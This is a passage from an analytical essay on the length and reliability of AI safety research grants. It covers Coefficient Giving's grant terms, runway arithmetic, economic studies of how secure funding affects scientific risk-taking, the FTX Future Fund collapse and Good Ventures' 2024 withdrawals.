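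A successful applicant now has "conditional approval" but no money. Coefficient's main company generally recommends grants to a partner, such as Good Ventures or a charity that holds one of its donor-advised funds, and the partner makes its own legal checks before paying. Coefficient can't legally promise the money until those checks are complete, but over 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have gone through, and most of the others failed to because the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024, the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits, 40 for foreign nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for foreign ones. On these figures, an American nonprofit would wait roughly two to four months in all for an ordinary grant, and five to seven for a multi-year one.

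After that, most grantees write no formal reports, and Coefficient's investigator typically calls or sends a form every six months. When the end date approaches, a grantee eligible for renewal goes through another investigation. It resembles the first but focuses more on what the group has achieved, and it can be quicker.

*The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, a Coefficient Giving guide, gives more detail about how grants end, but it describes a different team's practice, so it is only suggestive about AI grants. That team's standard grant lasts two years, and the team aims to start investigating renewal at least three months before the grant closes. If it decides against renewal, it often makes an exit grant, one more year of funding at the same annual level, so that the group can find other donors or shrink in an orderly way. The team does not guarantee exit grants, and one-off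 project grants usually end without one.

### What the recipient may do with the money

General support lets the director choose the research and save some of the money. Project grants are narrower. In 2025, for example, Good Ventures gave Redwood Research $1.1 million specifically for collaborations with outside researchers.

Project grants also make it hard to build a reserve. Coefficient Giving tells institutions with restricted grants to return any money they have not used by the end date, unless it agrees to an extension. Money promised under a signed contract counts as used. Coefficient also typically limits indirect costs, such as rent and accounting, to 15 percent of a project's direct costs, or 10 percent at universities. A laboratory funded entirely by project grants could have several million dollars in the bank and still be unable to pay anyone after its last project ended.

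Conditional funding, in which later payments depend on the group meeting a target, makes a grant shorter in practice than on paper. Suppose a funder announces $9 million over three years but will pay the last $3 million only if the group has hired ten researchers by the end of the second year. The director can count on only two years of funding. Candidates may hesitate to join without a guaranteed third year, which the group gets only if enough of them join. The condition gives the funder some protection against paying for a team that never forms, but the group loses the last $3 million if hiring goes badly.

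### The terms of some real grants

The table shows grants that Coefficient made or recommended, many under its old name, Open Philanthropy, and awards from the Alignment Project, the UK government's fund.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million | 5 years | $1.1 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, renewal | 2021 | $12.0 million | 5 years | $2.4 million |
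| Redwood Research, general support | 2022 | $10.7 million | 18 months | $7.1 million |
| FAR.AI, general support | 2024 | $2.2 million | 3 years | $0.7 million |
| FAR.AI, events and fieldbuilding | 2025 | $6.7 million | 2 years | $3.3 million |
| FAR.AI, research and new programmes | 2025 | $28.7 million | 3 years | $9.6 million |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | over $70 million | 2 years | over $35 million |
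| Epoch AI, renewal | 2026 | $68 million | 3 years | $22.7 million |
| Alignment Project, typical award | 2026 | £50,000 to £1 million | not stated | – |

The longest grants went to a university. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI with a five-year grant, partly because long-term support would make it easier for him to hire (Open Philanthropy, 2016). The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million. Academic funders offered longer terms. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, was giving him $1.5 million over ten years, and he had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, also over ten years. The 2021 renewal provided $11,955,246 over another five years (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley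 — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*), which doubled the centre's annual support and brought the period covered by the two grants to about ten years.

Redwood's support has grown much more in size than in length. According to Open Philanthropy, it began with four general support grants totalling $9.4 million in 2021. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. Redwood now receives about five times as much per year as under that grant, but the term is only six months longer.

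Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and a TNW headline described the group as running on that grant. In September 2026, Coefficient described a grant to Redwood of $70 million or more over two years as a recent recommendation. The $36 million was probably a separate grant rather than the first yearly instalment of the $70 million, since Redwood received it some ten months before Coefficient called the larger sum recent. It is unclear whether the $70 million includes any of the earlier grant. If it includes all of it, the new money could be as little as $34 million. If it includes none, the two grants total at least $106 million. Either way, the funding ends around autumn 2028.

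Epoch AI's renewal is longer, at three years. Coefficient says it is more than double the total it gave Epoch over the previous four years, so the earlier support averaged less than $8.5 million a year, compared with almost $23 million now. The grant is evidence of the terms Coefficient offers, but not of support for alignment research itself.

Most of the money for FAR.AI, a technical safety group founded in 2022, seems to have come from Coefficient, even though the group appears to have the broadest backing. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*,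 a copy of the funder's description, lists a grant of $28.7 million over three years from September 2025. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists another $6.65 million over two years from April. Together, the two grants come to $35.3 million, more than the $30 million in the announcement's title.

The big grant should end in about September 2028, and FAR.AI has set its main targets for the same year, including three to five "major technical breakthroughs". Two smaller grants, the fieldbuilding grant and the three-year grant in Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, run out earlier, around April 2027. The staggered end dates help a little, because FAR.AI will learn something about its funder's intentions before the big grant is up for renewal.

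Alignment Project awards are much smaller. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million contribution to the fund, gives the typical range as £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with computing resources. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, the smallest award pays for one person for six months and the largest for five people for two years. Either could be very useful to a professor with a permanent post, but neither would let a nonprofit offer anyone a long-term job.

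The typical grant is probably shorter than these prominent ones. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million, with single projects lasting six months to two years. Coefficient's later *Request for Proposals*, for work on AI governance, gave one to two years as typical.

### When can a director promise a new hire a full year?

A laboratory's runway is the number of months it can operate on money it already holds or has been promised. If a laboratory depends on one three-year grant, and the funder renews it only on the last day, the runway falls steadily from 36 months to zero and then jumps back to 36. The average is 18 months.

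If the funder instead adds a year at every anniversary, the runway falls from 36 months to 24 each year, then returns to 36, and averages 30. The laboratory spends the same amount each year in both cases, and only the timing of the promises differs.

A responsible director also keeps a reserve for closing down, to cover notice periods and let people finish their papers. Suppose the reserve is three months of the budget and renewal takes six months, the top of Coefficient's range for multi-year grants. The director then has to start the renewal by month 27 to get an answer by month 33, before touching the reserve.

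Hiring becomes difficult well before then. To promise a new researcher a full year, the laboratory needs 12 months of money plus the three-month reserve, or 15 months. A 36-month grant leaves that much only until month 21, so the director can't promise anyone a full year from then until the answer arrives in month 33.

More generally, if the answer arrives *a* months before the grant ends, the period without a full-year promise lasts

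15 − a months

This formula does not include the length of the grant. A longer grant makes these periods less frequent but does not shorten them.

| Terms | Shortest runway | Average runway | Time when the director can't promise a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, answer three months before the end | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months in every 24 |
| Three years, answer on the last day | 0 | 18 months | 15 months in every 36 |
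| Three years, answer three months before the end | 3 months | 21 months | 12 months in every 36 |
| Five years, answer three months before the end | 3 months | 33 months | 12 months in every 60 |
| Three years, extended by a year every year | 24 months | 30 months | never |

To avoid this problem in an ordinary grant, the funder would have to decide on renewal 15 months before the grant ends, so a six-month renewal process would have to begin 21 months before the end. In a three-year grant that is month 15, which seems feasible. In a two-year grant it is month 3, when the investigator would have almost nothing to evaluate. Starting three months before the end, the minimum Coefficient's farm animal team aims for, works if the process finishes within those three months, but a six-month process would finish three months after the money ran out.

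Annual extensions solve this but need a decision every year, and Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its work. A guaranteed exit grant would take less staff time. The funder would promise at the start to pay for one more year if it chose not to renew. A laboratory that learned of the decision three months before its grant ended would then always have at least 15 months of money, and the director could always promise a year. Coefficient's farm animal team already makes many exit grants, but a director can't plan around one that is left to the funder's discretion.

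Laboratories with several grants or large savings are safer than this example suggests. Many researchers also accept jobs that aren't guaranteed to last a year, especially if they could easily find another. People who would have to give up a secure post are the hardest to recruit on these terms.

### Fast decisions and long commitments

Coefficient has recently focused on making grants faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few applicants have his standing, so most presumably wait longer. In its 2025 call for research, Coefficient aimed to respond to a 300-word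 pitch within two weeks and to decide within roughly two months.

Manifund, a smaller funder, lets selected individuals ("regrantors") give away money on their own judgement. Manifund (2026) describes this as fast and low-friction, citing the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus. This research group later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund chose this success for a fundraising appeal, so it reveals little about how such grants usually turn out. Still, a small grant can be enough to start a group if a larger funder later takes over.

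The Alignment Project was slower. It opened in July 2025 and received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the proposals to expert reviewers. It funded 60, or about one in thirteen applicants. It announced the awards alongside OpenAI's contribution, which Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* dates to February 19, 2026, about seven months after the launch. Someone between jobs may not be able to wait that long, as a mathematician with a salary can.

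A faster renewal process lengthens a laboratory's planning horizon only if the funder uses it to answer earlier. If the renewal in the example took 12 days instead of six months, the director could apply in month 32 instead of month 27. But the answer would still come in month 33, and the laboratory would still have the same year without a full-year funding promise.

Coefficient also has a reason to value speed over long grants. It thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within the next few years. A funder with that view will see less point in reserving money for 2031. But Coefficient says it is uncertain about this, and considers most of its work worth doing even if progress is slower.

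### Why Bell's researchers trusted a yearly budget

Redwood and FAR.AI have more security on paper than a physicist at Bell Labs had in 1965, because Bell's budgets ran for only a year. But Bell's researchers expected their funding to continue, partly because a manager had to justify stopping a project, whereas a grant has an end date and someone has to justify renewing it. Even a funder that is pleased with the work can leave a laboratory short of money by acting late.

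Bell's researchers also had permanent jobs with a large company. A scientist whose experiment lost its equipment funding still had a salary and could move to another problem in the same building. In a small nonprofit, one grant often pays for the experiment, the salary and the building, so all three are at risk when it ends.

Grantees have some reason to expect renewal. Redwood has received several rounds of support since 2021, and the Berkeley centre and Epoch both received more funding at renewal. But these groups are well known partly because their funding continued, so a director would learn more from the proportion of eligible grants that Coefficient renews than from examples like these.

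The donors' plans set an outer limit on the funding. In remarks published by Stanford PACS (2026), the university's philanthropy research centre, Cari Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune. At the 2026 pace, it could last about ten years, which would still allow several renewals of a three-year grant. Bell's income had no such limit while the monopoly lasted. A physicist who joined in 1946 at 25 would have been 62 or 63 at the breakup, so someone could spend almost an entire career there before the source of the money changed.

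## Does longer funding change what scientists attempt?

Economists have tested whether secure funding leads scientists to attempt bolder research or only lets them continue the same work in greater comfort. Most of the evidence comes from American university scientists. Many of these studies draw on Gustavo Manso's model of how to pay someone who can either repeat a method that works or try one that might work better.

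### Why an early review favours the known method

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a researcher who works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The researcher can use an established method with a known success rate or an untried one whose success rate is unknown. The untried method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the established one. A patient researcher tries it once, keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the established method. This can be worthwhile even at poor odds, because the researcher can use the result to choose a method for the second period, and the result is more valuable when more periods remain.

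Suppose a laboratory has six years, which it divides into three two-year projects. With the known method, each project has a 70 percent chance of a useful result, so the laboratory can expect 2.1 results in six years. It also has an untried idea, with a 50 percent chance of being sound. A sound idea would produce a result in every period. An unsound one would produce nothing, and the laboratory would return to the known method after two years. With six years of guaranteed money, the untried idea produces on average

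0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 2.2 results

so it is the better choice. Now suppose the funder pays for two years and adds the other four only if the laboratory already has a result. The known method then produces 0.7 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 1.68 results on average and the untried idea 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The known method is now better, although nothing about the science has changed.

| Funder's rule | Known method | Untried idea |
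|---|---|---|
| Six years guaranteed | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| Four more years only after an early result | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| The same, plus one final year for laboratories that fail | 1.79 | 1.68 |
| The same, plus two final years for laboratories that fail | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| Four more years for every success and 80 percent of failures | 2.02 | 2.06 |

A final year or two of funding narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The untried idea becomes the better choice only if the funder renews at least 64 percent of the laboratories that have no results after two years. Slow ideas do even worse under an early review. If a sound idea needed three years to produce its first result, every laboratory that tried it would fail the review.

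In Manso's model, the researcher can also slack off, and the employer sees the results but not the method that produced them. Paying for early success is then a poor way to encourage exploration, because the known method is more likely to succeed early. The best contract holds the reward back until the second period and pays it for two successes in a row or for a success that follows a failure.

Sometimes the best contract even pays the researcher for an early failure. In the example, the untried idea is 1.67 times as likely as the known method to fail in the first period (50 percent against 30), but only 1.02 times as likely to succeed twice in a row (50 percent against 49). An early failure is therefore better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried the new idea. Since paying for failure also tempts people to do nothing, the contract must also offer a larger reward for later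 success.

An employer who can offer only short contracts has to pay for each period's result within that period's contract. If an untried method takes enough extra effort, no series of such contracts will persuade a researcher to try it. Grant-makers reward researchers mainly with further funding, not wages, but they face a similar problem when they can't commit in advance to renewing a grant.

The threat of losing funding discourages slacking, but it also pushes people towards known methods. Either effect can be larger, so Manso doesn't conclude that funders should renew everyone.

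### Biologists with a lenient first review

In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. It worked within four years, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it, but he wrote that the NIH would have ended his funding if he had not had strong data in time.

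Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, use this story to introduce a study of scientists who did not have to gamble in this way. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit that lives largely on its own endowment, appoints biologists as "investigators" and funds them while they stay at their universities. Its terms differ from those of the NIH's standard project grant in several ways at once:

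| | NIH project grant | Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 3 to 5 years | 5 years, typically with at least one renewal |
| First review | As strict as later ones | Lenient, with an interest in new and uncertain projects |
| If the funder stops | Money ends | Two more years of funding while the scientist looks for other sources |
| What the money is for | A named project | The scientist, who may change direction |
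| Feedback | Varies in depth | Detailed, from leading scientists |

Much as its stated terms suggest, Hughes tolerated early failure but did not fund scientists indefinitely regardless of what they produced. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 percent of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's recent publications helped predict the outcome of the second review but not the first.

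Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 investigators whom Hughes appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. They estimated each person's chance of being appointed by Hughes from their publications, earlier NIH funding, gender, degree, type of laboratory and career stage. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

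By this method, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent. The increase was 55 percent for papers in the top 5 percent by citations and 97 percent for those in the top 1 percent.

The investigators also had more failures. After adjusting for the papers' ages, they published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. They also seemed to publish more papers in the bottom quarter of all life-science papers by citations, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on. If the committee had simply picked the most talented people, that would explain the extra successes but not the extra failures.

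The investigators also changed subjects more than the prize winners did. The keywords of their earlier and later papers overlapped about 10 percent less. They worked on newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

These benefits took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate, and the prize winners may have been slightly ahead in highly cited papers. A funder that counted publications after two or three years, when most large alignment grants end, would have seen no reason to continue.

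Selection may still explain part of the difference, since Hughes's judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Its investigators also had larger budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than the NIH's scientists. Ambitious students may have sought out their laboratories. Even if Hughes did cause the whole change, the study can't separate the effect of five-year terms from the effects of money, freedom and good advice. It is therefore strong evidence for the whole package, but much weaker evidence that longer terms alone would have the same effect.

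### Changing one term at a time

Random assignment can separate these effects, though so far it has done so in more artificial settings. Manso and Florian Ederer asked 379 people, according to the business website SmartCompany, to run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants could fine-tune the previous manager's choices, or move the stand and change the product completely. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, one group earned a fixed wage, another earned half the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third earned half the profits from only the last ten.

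Among people paid only for profits in the last ten rounds, 80 percent ended up in the best location, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Pay For Performance*, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those who earned a share of profits from the start. The threat of dismissal also reduced exploration, and a severance payment offset some of that effect.

Everyone in the experiment had the same 20 rounds, so the results support judging people later but don't show whether giving them more time helps. A three-year grant with a demanding check after twelve months may encourage less exploration than a two-year grant without one. But the lemonade sellers in the experiment learned their profit after every round, whereas a researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea was good. Researchers in China and Singapore have registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication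 of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*. They planned to finish in April 2026, but the registry entry lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

Scientists' own answers suggest that length has a smaller effect. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed 4,175 professors in all major fields at about 150 American institutions. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant of a randomly chosen size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, which included taking more risk, working faster and starting on less familiar subjects.

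Across the whole sample, longer grants did not make professors noticeably more likely to choose riskier projects. Doubling a grant's length did reduce the share who prioritized speed by about four percentage points. It also raised the share choosing riskier projects by about seven points more among professors with tenure, a permanent academic post, than among those without it. The economists suggest that untenured professors may face job reviews too soon for a longer grant to matter.

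In a second exercise, the professors compared a grant of two to five years with one of six to ten years, and named the amount that would make the longer one equally attractive. Myers and Tham summarised the answers by giving each grant a value of

A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

where A is the total amount, D is the number of years, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much money matters relative to time. They estimated γ at about 0.77. On this formula, a three-year grant of $900,000 is worth as much to the average professor as a six-year grant of about $730,000. The professor would give up only $170,000 for three more years, or about $57,000 a year.

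This low price partly reflects the professors' circumstances. On average they had $431,000 of research money guaranteed over the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000, so the end of any one grant was rarely a disaster. The longer grant would also pay much less per year, about $122,000 instead of $300,000 in the example above. A nonprofit that pays its staff from the grant would have to lay people off on those terms. It would benefit from more years at the same annual budget, an option the survey did not cover.

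The answers are also only predictions about hypothetical money, and 3.3 percent of the professors who received the invitation completed the survey. Myers and Tham found that respondents were similar to the others in funding and publications, but the survey could still miss how a decade of secure funding affects someone's ambitions.

### What a late renewal costs

A laboratory can lose the people it would need for a long project if its money arrives late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied NIH project grants that came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018 and were eventually renewed. About one in five laboratories waited more than 30 days for the money after the old grant ended, and half of those waited at least 88 days.

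The economists used university payrolls to find everyone these laboratories employed, and tax records to follow their jobs. They compared people whose laboratories had a funding gap with people whose laboratories had continuous funding, before and after the renewal date. Their data cover about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single major grant and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with two or more.

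In laboratories with a single grant, a funding gap made people three percentage points more likely to have no job in the US, an increase of about 40 percent. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of the additional people without a US job appear to have left the country, and most published less than before. Those who kept working in the US earned 20 percent less than their counterparts. The share without a US job rose most among graduate students and recent PhDs, by 6.1 points, while faculty members' jobs were unaffected. In laboratories with several major grants, a gap had no measurable effect on anyone's job or pay.

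A funding gap of more than three months did no more damage than a shorter one, perhaps because people start looking for other work as soon as their jobs are in doubt. One laboratory head told the economists about a technician who had already taken a new job when the money came. Another had to give staff six months' warning, under a union contract, if funding was not yet secure. Universities could offer some money to cover a gap, but seldom enough to keep people.

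Tham and colleagues measured what happened to people when funding was interrupted, not which projects they chose, so the study doesn't show that interruptions make research more cautious. For an alignment laboratory, the study is mainly a reason to want early funding decisions and a second source of money.

### Laboratories without a university behind them

The biologists with Hughes appointments had university posts, and so did the professors who told Myers and Tham that longer grants would make them bolder. The results therefore apply most directly to alignment researchers who can fail at a project and keep their jobs, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Many nonprofit researchers lack this protection, and their laboratory may close when its main grant ends.

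This could make longer grants either less or more useful to nonprofits. Nonprofit researchers resemble the untenured professors, whose willingness to take risks increased less with longer grants than that of tenured professors. But a longer grant doesn't change the university timetable that an untenured professor's job depends on. A nonprofit researcher's job often depends on the grant itself, so a long grant gives them some of the security that tenure gives a professor. It seems likely to encourage risk if it leaves time to recover from a failed project, as in the six-year example, but an extra six months probably wouldn't.

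Hughes investigators also took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks possible, a similar delay would remove much of the benefit of longer funding. Alignment researchers may be able to move faster, since many experiments on AI models take only days or weeks. Theoretical work, for which long horizons seem most important, does not have this advantage.

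To reward late success, a funder must be able to recognise it. Azoulay and his colleagues could count citations, an imperfect but useful measure in biology. A highly cited alignment method may still fail on systems more capable than those its inventors tested. If nobody can tell a promising failure from an ordinary one, a lenient funder will also keep funding groups that have run out of ideas. Hughes relied on panels of eminent scientists to judge its investigators, and the economists doubted that it could greatly expand this system without a loss of quality.

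Losing staff may also have different consequences in alignment. The biologists who left after a funding gap mostly published less, and those who stayed in the US earned less. An alignment researcher who leaves a nonprofit may find a well-paid job at an AI company and continue similar work there, but the nonprofit would lose a project that the company might have no reason to pursue.

None of these studies followed alignment nonprofits or compared real grants that differed only in length. A large funder could make that comparison among alignment nonprofits by choosing groups in the usual way, then funding half for three years and half for six at the same annual budget. It could then compare the projects each half started, including those that failed. Even with 200 groups, about the number of technical safety grants Coefficient made in 2025, the trial could reliably detect only a difference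 of at least about 20 percentage points in the share of groups that chose riskier work. A seven-point difference, like the one between tenured professors and the rest, would probably go undetected.

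## What happens when a large funder changes course?

A grant can end for reasons unrelated to the grantee's work. The funder may collapse, leave the field, or decide that other work in the field matters more. AI safety groups have lost grants for each of these reasons since 2022.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. By June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million.

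Sixty of those 76 came through regrantors, more than 100 people with budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. One regrantor recommended $5 million for Ought, a group building a research assistant from a language model. Through an open call for applications, the fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell to work on alignment theory. Excluding those two grants, the average AI grant was about $180,000, enough to pay one or two people for a year. The fund also gave more than 20 university students $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety.

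FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and a jury later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned at once (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Some researchers at leading universities never received the money they were counting on. Others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Many recipients of grants paid after mid-August 2022 had to return them. Nobody appears to have published a total for the AI safety grants that were never paid or were returned to FTX's creditors.

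A funder's collapse is worse for grantees than an ordinary refusal to renew because creditors may reclaim grants already paid. Suppose a small group received $600,000 in September 2022 to cover two years and had spent $50,000 by November. The remaining $550,000 would normally last 22 months, but if creditors could reclaim the full $600,000, the group would be $50,000 short.

Open Philanthropy filled part of the gap. In November 2022, it invited applications from Future Fund grantees in its own focus areas, including AI risk. Grantees could apply if they had never received their money, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for creditors. Open Philanthropy gave $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland group led by Tom Goldstein, who studies how neural networks generalise. It gave another $753,162 to help individual grantees with career changes. Its total support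 was larger, since it listed many of the other grants separately.

Even so, it was a bad time to need a new funder, because Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments to what it then called longtermist work, mainly AI risk, biosecurity and efforts to recruit people into both. It honoured its existing commitments and paid to avoid damaging disruption at its core grantees. Other groups mostly had to wait until it lifted the pause in early 2023.

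Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, explained how the collapse changed Open Philanthropy's own calculations. It had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, a forecast he called very wrong in hindsight. Without that money, expected future funding for the field fell by more than half. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the value of funding grows with its logarithm:

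V = k × ln(F)

where V is the value of all the work in a field, F the total funding and k a constant. The next dollar is then worth k / F. If F falls to 40 percent of its earlier level, the next dollar is worth 2.5 times as much, because good projects that someone else would have paid for are now looking for money.

The loss of FTX, the field's newest funder, in 2022 made the field more attractive to Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, but also led Open Philanthropy to demand more from each grant. A laboratory that had never taken money from FTX could now be refused a grant because better projects had lost their funding. Open Philanthropy also had less to spend. Its available assets fell by roughly half that year, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and by March 2024 they had recovered only half of the loss.

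### Good Ventures leaves some areas

Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 were much smaller and were not caused by a shortage of money. Good Ventures announced that it would leave several "sub-causes", which together accounted for less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It would also stop expanding into new causes by default. It explained that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in and had time for. It added that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

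The percentages measure the change as a share of the donor's total giving. Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million in 2023, most of it from Good Ventures, and 5 percent of $750 million is about $38 million. If a small area lost that much funding and had no other large donor, few of its groups would survive.

Good Ventures told the affected grantees before its announcement and apologised to them. Open Philanthropy also apologised, for the unwelcome surprise and for failing to anticipate it. Neither announcement said how much notice the grantees had or whether they would receive exit grants, and neither fully listed the excluded areas. Open Philanthropy named research on whether digital minds could matter morally as one area it had hoped to explore and now could not. People in the field believed that the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates was also affected. Moskovitz later explained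 that he was avoiding detail because each new detail gave critics more to attack. That may have spared him some arguments, but groups near the edge of an excluded area had to guess whether the exclusion covered them.

Oliver Habryka was among the most persistent critics. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI alignment and whose community calls itself rationalist. Habryka described the new policy as a blacklist of that community. He thought the policy had a lot to do with concern for the donors' reputations, and that Good Ventures was abandoning the kind of unusual work that had drawn Tallinn and other donors into the field. He was not neutral, since he wanted funding for this work himself and considered Good Ventures' giving harmful overall.

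In reply, Moskovitz agreed that the policy was broad. He explained that he could not get to know everyone in the community and had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust its members by default. But he objected to the idea that he cared only about reputation. He said each area also took up his attention, energy and political influence, and he felt responsible for whatever his money supported. He hoped other donors would fund the work he was leaving.

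In what seems to have been an earlier cut, Open Philanthropy had also stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong, according to Habryka. This was a large part of why Lightcone gave up work on Lightspeed Grants, a scheme to help donors besides Tallinn distribute money. The field's biggest funder thus helped end a project that might have made the field less dependent on it. Moskovitz said he too wanted more donors, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

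The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the tone of the argument suggests. Donors can run out of patience as well as money, and a grantee cannot measure how much is left. Good Ventures made this decision, so Open Philanthropy's staff could not protect the grantees. A few months earlier, Berger had written that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved and would influence some decisions his staff had recently made alone, which was a warning of sorts.

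In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again willing to consider work on digital minds, along with right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas case by case. The change could not help any group that had already closed.

### Counting the technical grants

Technical alignment research largely escaped the 2024 withdrawals, but Open Philanthropy had already been giving it less money. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (Barnes, 2024) sorts by research area every grant the funder filed under risks from advanced AI, except those for policy. Barnes spent a few hours on the analysis in October 2024, using the funder's public database.

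He found $28 million of technical grants so far in 2024, of which 68 percent was for evaluations, tests that measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on ways to test AI agents. Everything else had shrunk:

| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024, projected | $10.8 million |

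That is a drop of about 83 percent in two years. Barnes worried that the testing would give people an excellent understanding of when dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them.

He warned that his quick method contained errors. He classified most grants by name alone, which works for a grant called "interpretability research" (the study of what happens inside a model) but not well for one called "general support". His projection also seems to assume that grants would continue at the same pace to the end of the year. The other 32 percent of $28 million is about $9 million, and scaling that from ten months to twelve gives $10.8 million.

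The database also records a multi-year grant all at once. Redwood Research's $10.7 million grant in 2022, for example, was meant to last 18 months. If Barnes counted it in full, it made up 17 percent of his 2022 total, although Redwood must have spent part of it later. The money available to laboratories therefore fell less sharply than the grants did.

The funder's own figures for 2024 are higher:

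| Source | What it covers | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes | Technical grants in the database by October | $28 million |
| Berger, writing in March 2025 | Technical safety research, whole year | about $50 million |
| Coefficient Giving, writing in September 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million |

Most of the difference between $28 million and $168 million arises because the larger figure covers a wider category. Berger's later figure for technical safety in 2024 was $46 million, so the other $122 million went to security, training people and starting organisations. A smaller gap remains between Barnes's $28 million and the $46 million to $50 million that Berger reported. Barnes's count left out the last months of the year and grants that Open Philanthropy had advised other donors to make. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that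 the database generally omitted those advised grants. Barnes also counted as technical work some fieldbuilding that the funder may have recorded elsewhere, which would narrow the gap.

Berger estimated that about $25 million went to benchmarks for AI agents in 2024. That leaves about $25 million for other technical work, though some of it may have paid for other kinds of evaluation. This is more than twice Barnes's projection but still 60 percent less than Barnes counted for 2022. Berger and Barnes used different methods, but the drop looks too large for that alone to explain it.

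### Why the funder was slow, and why it sped up

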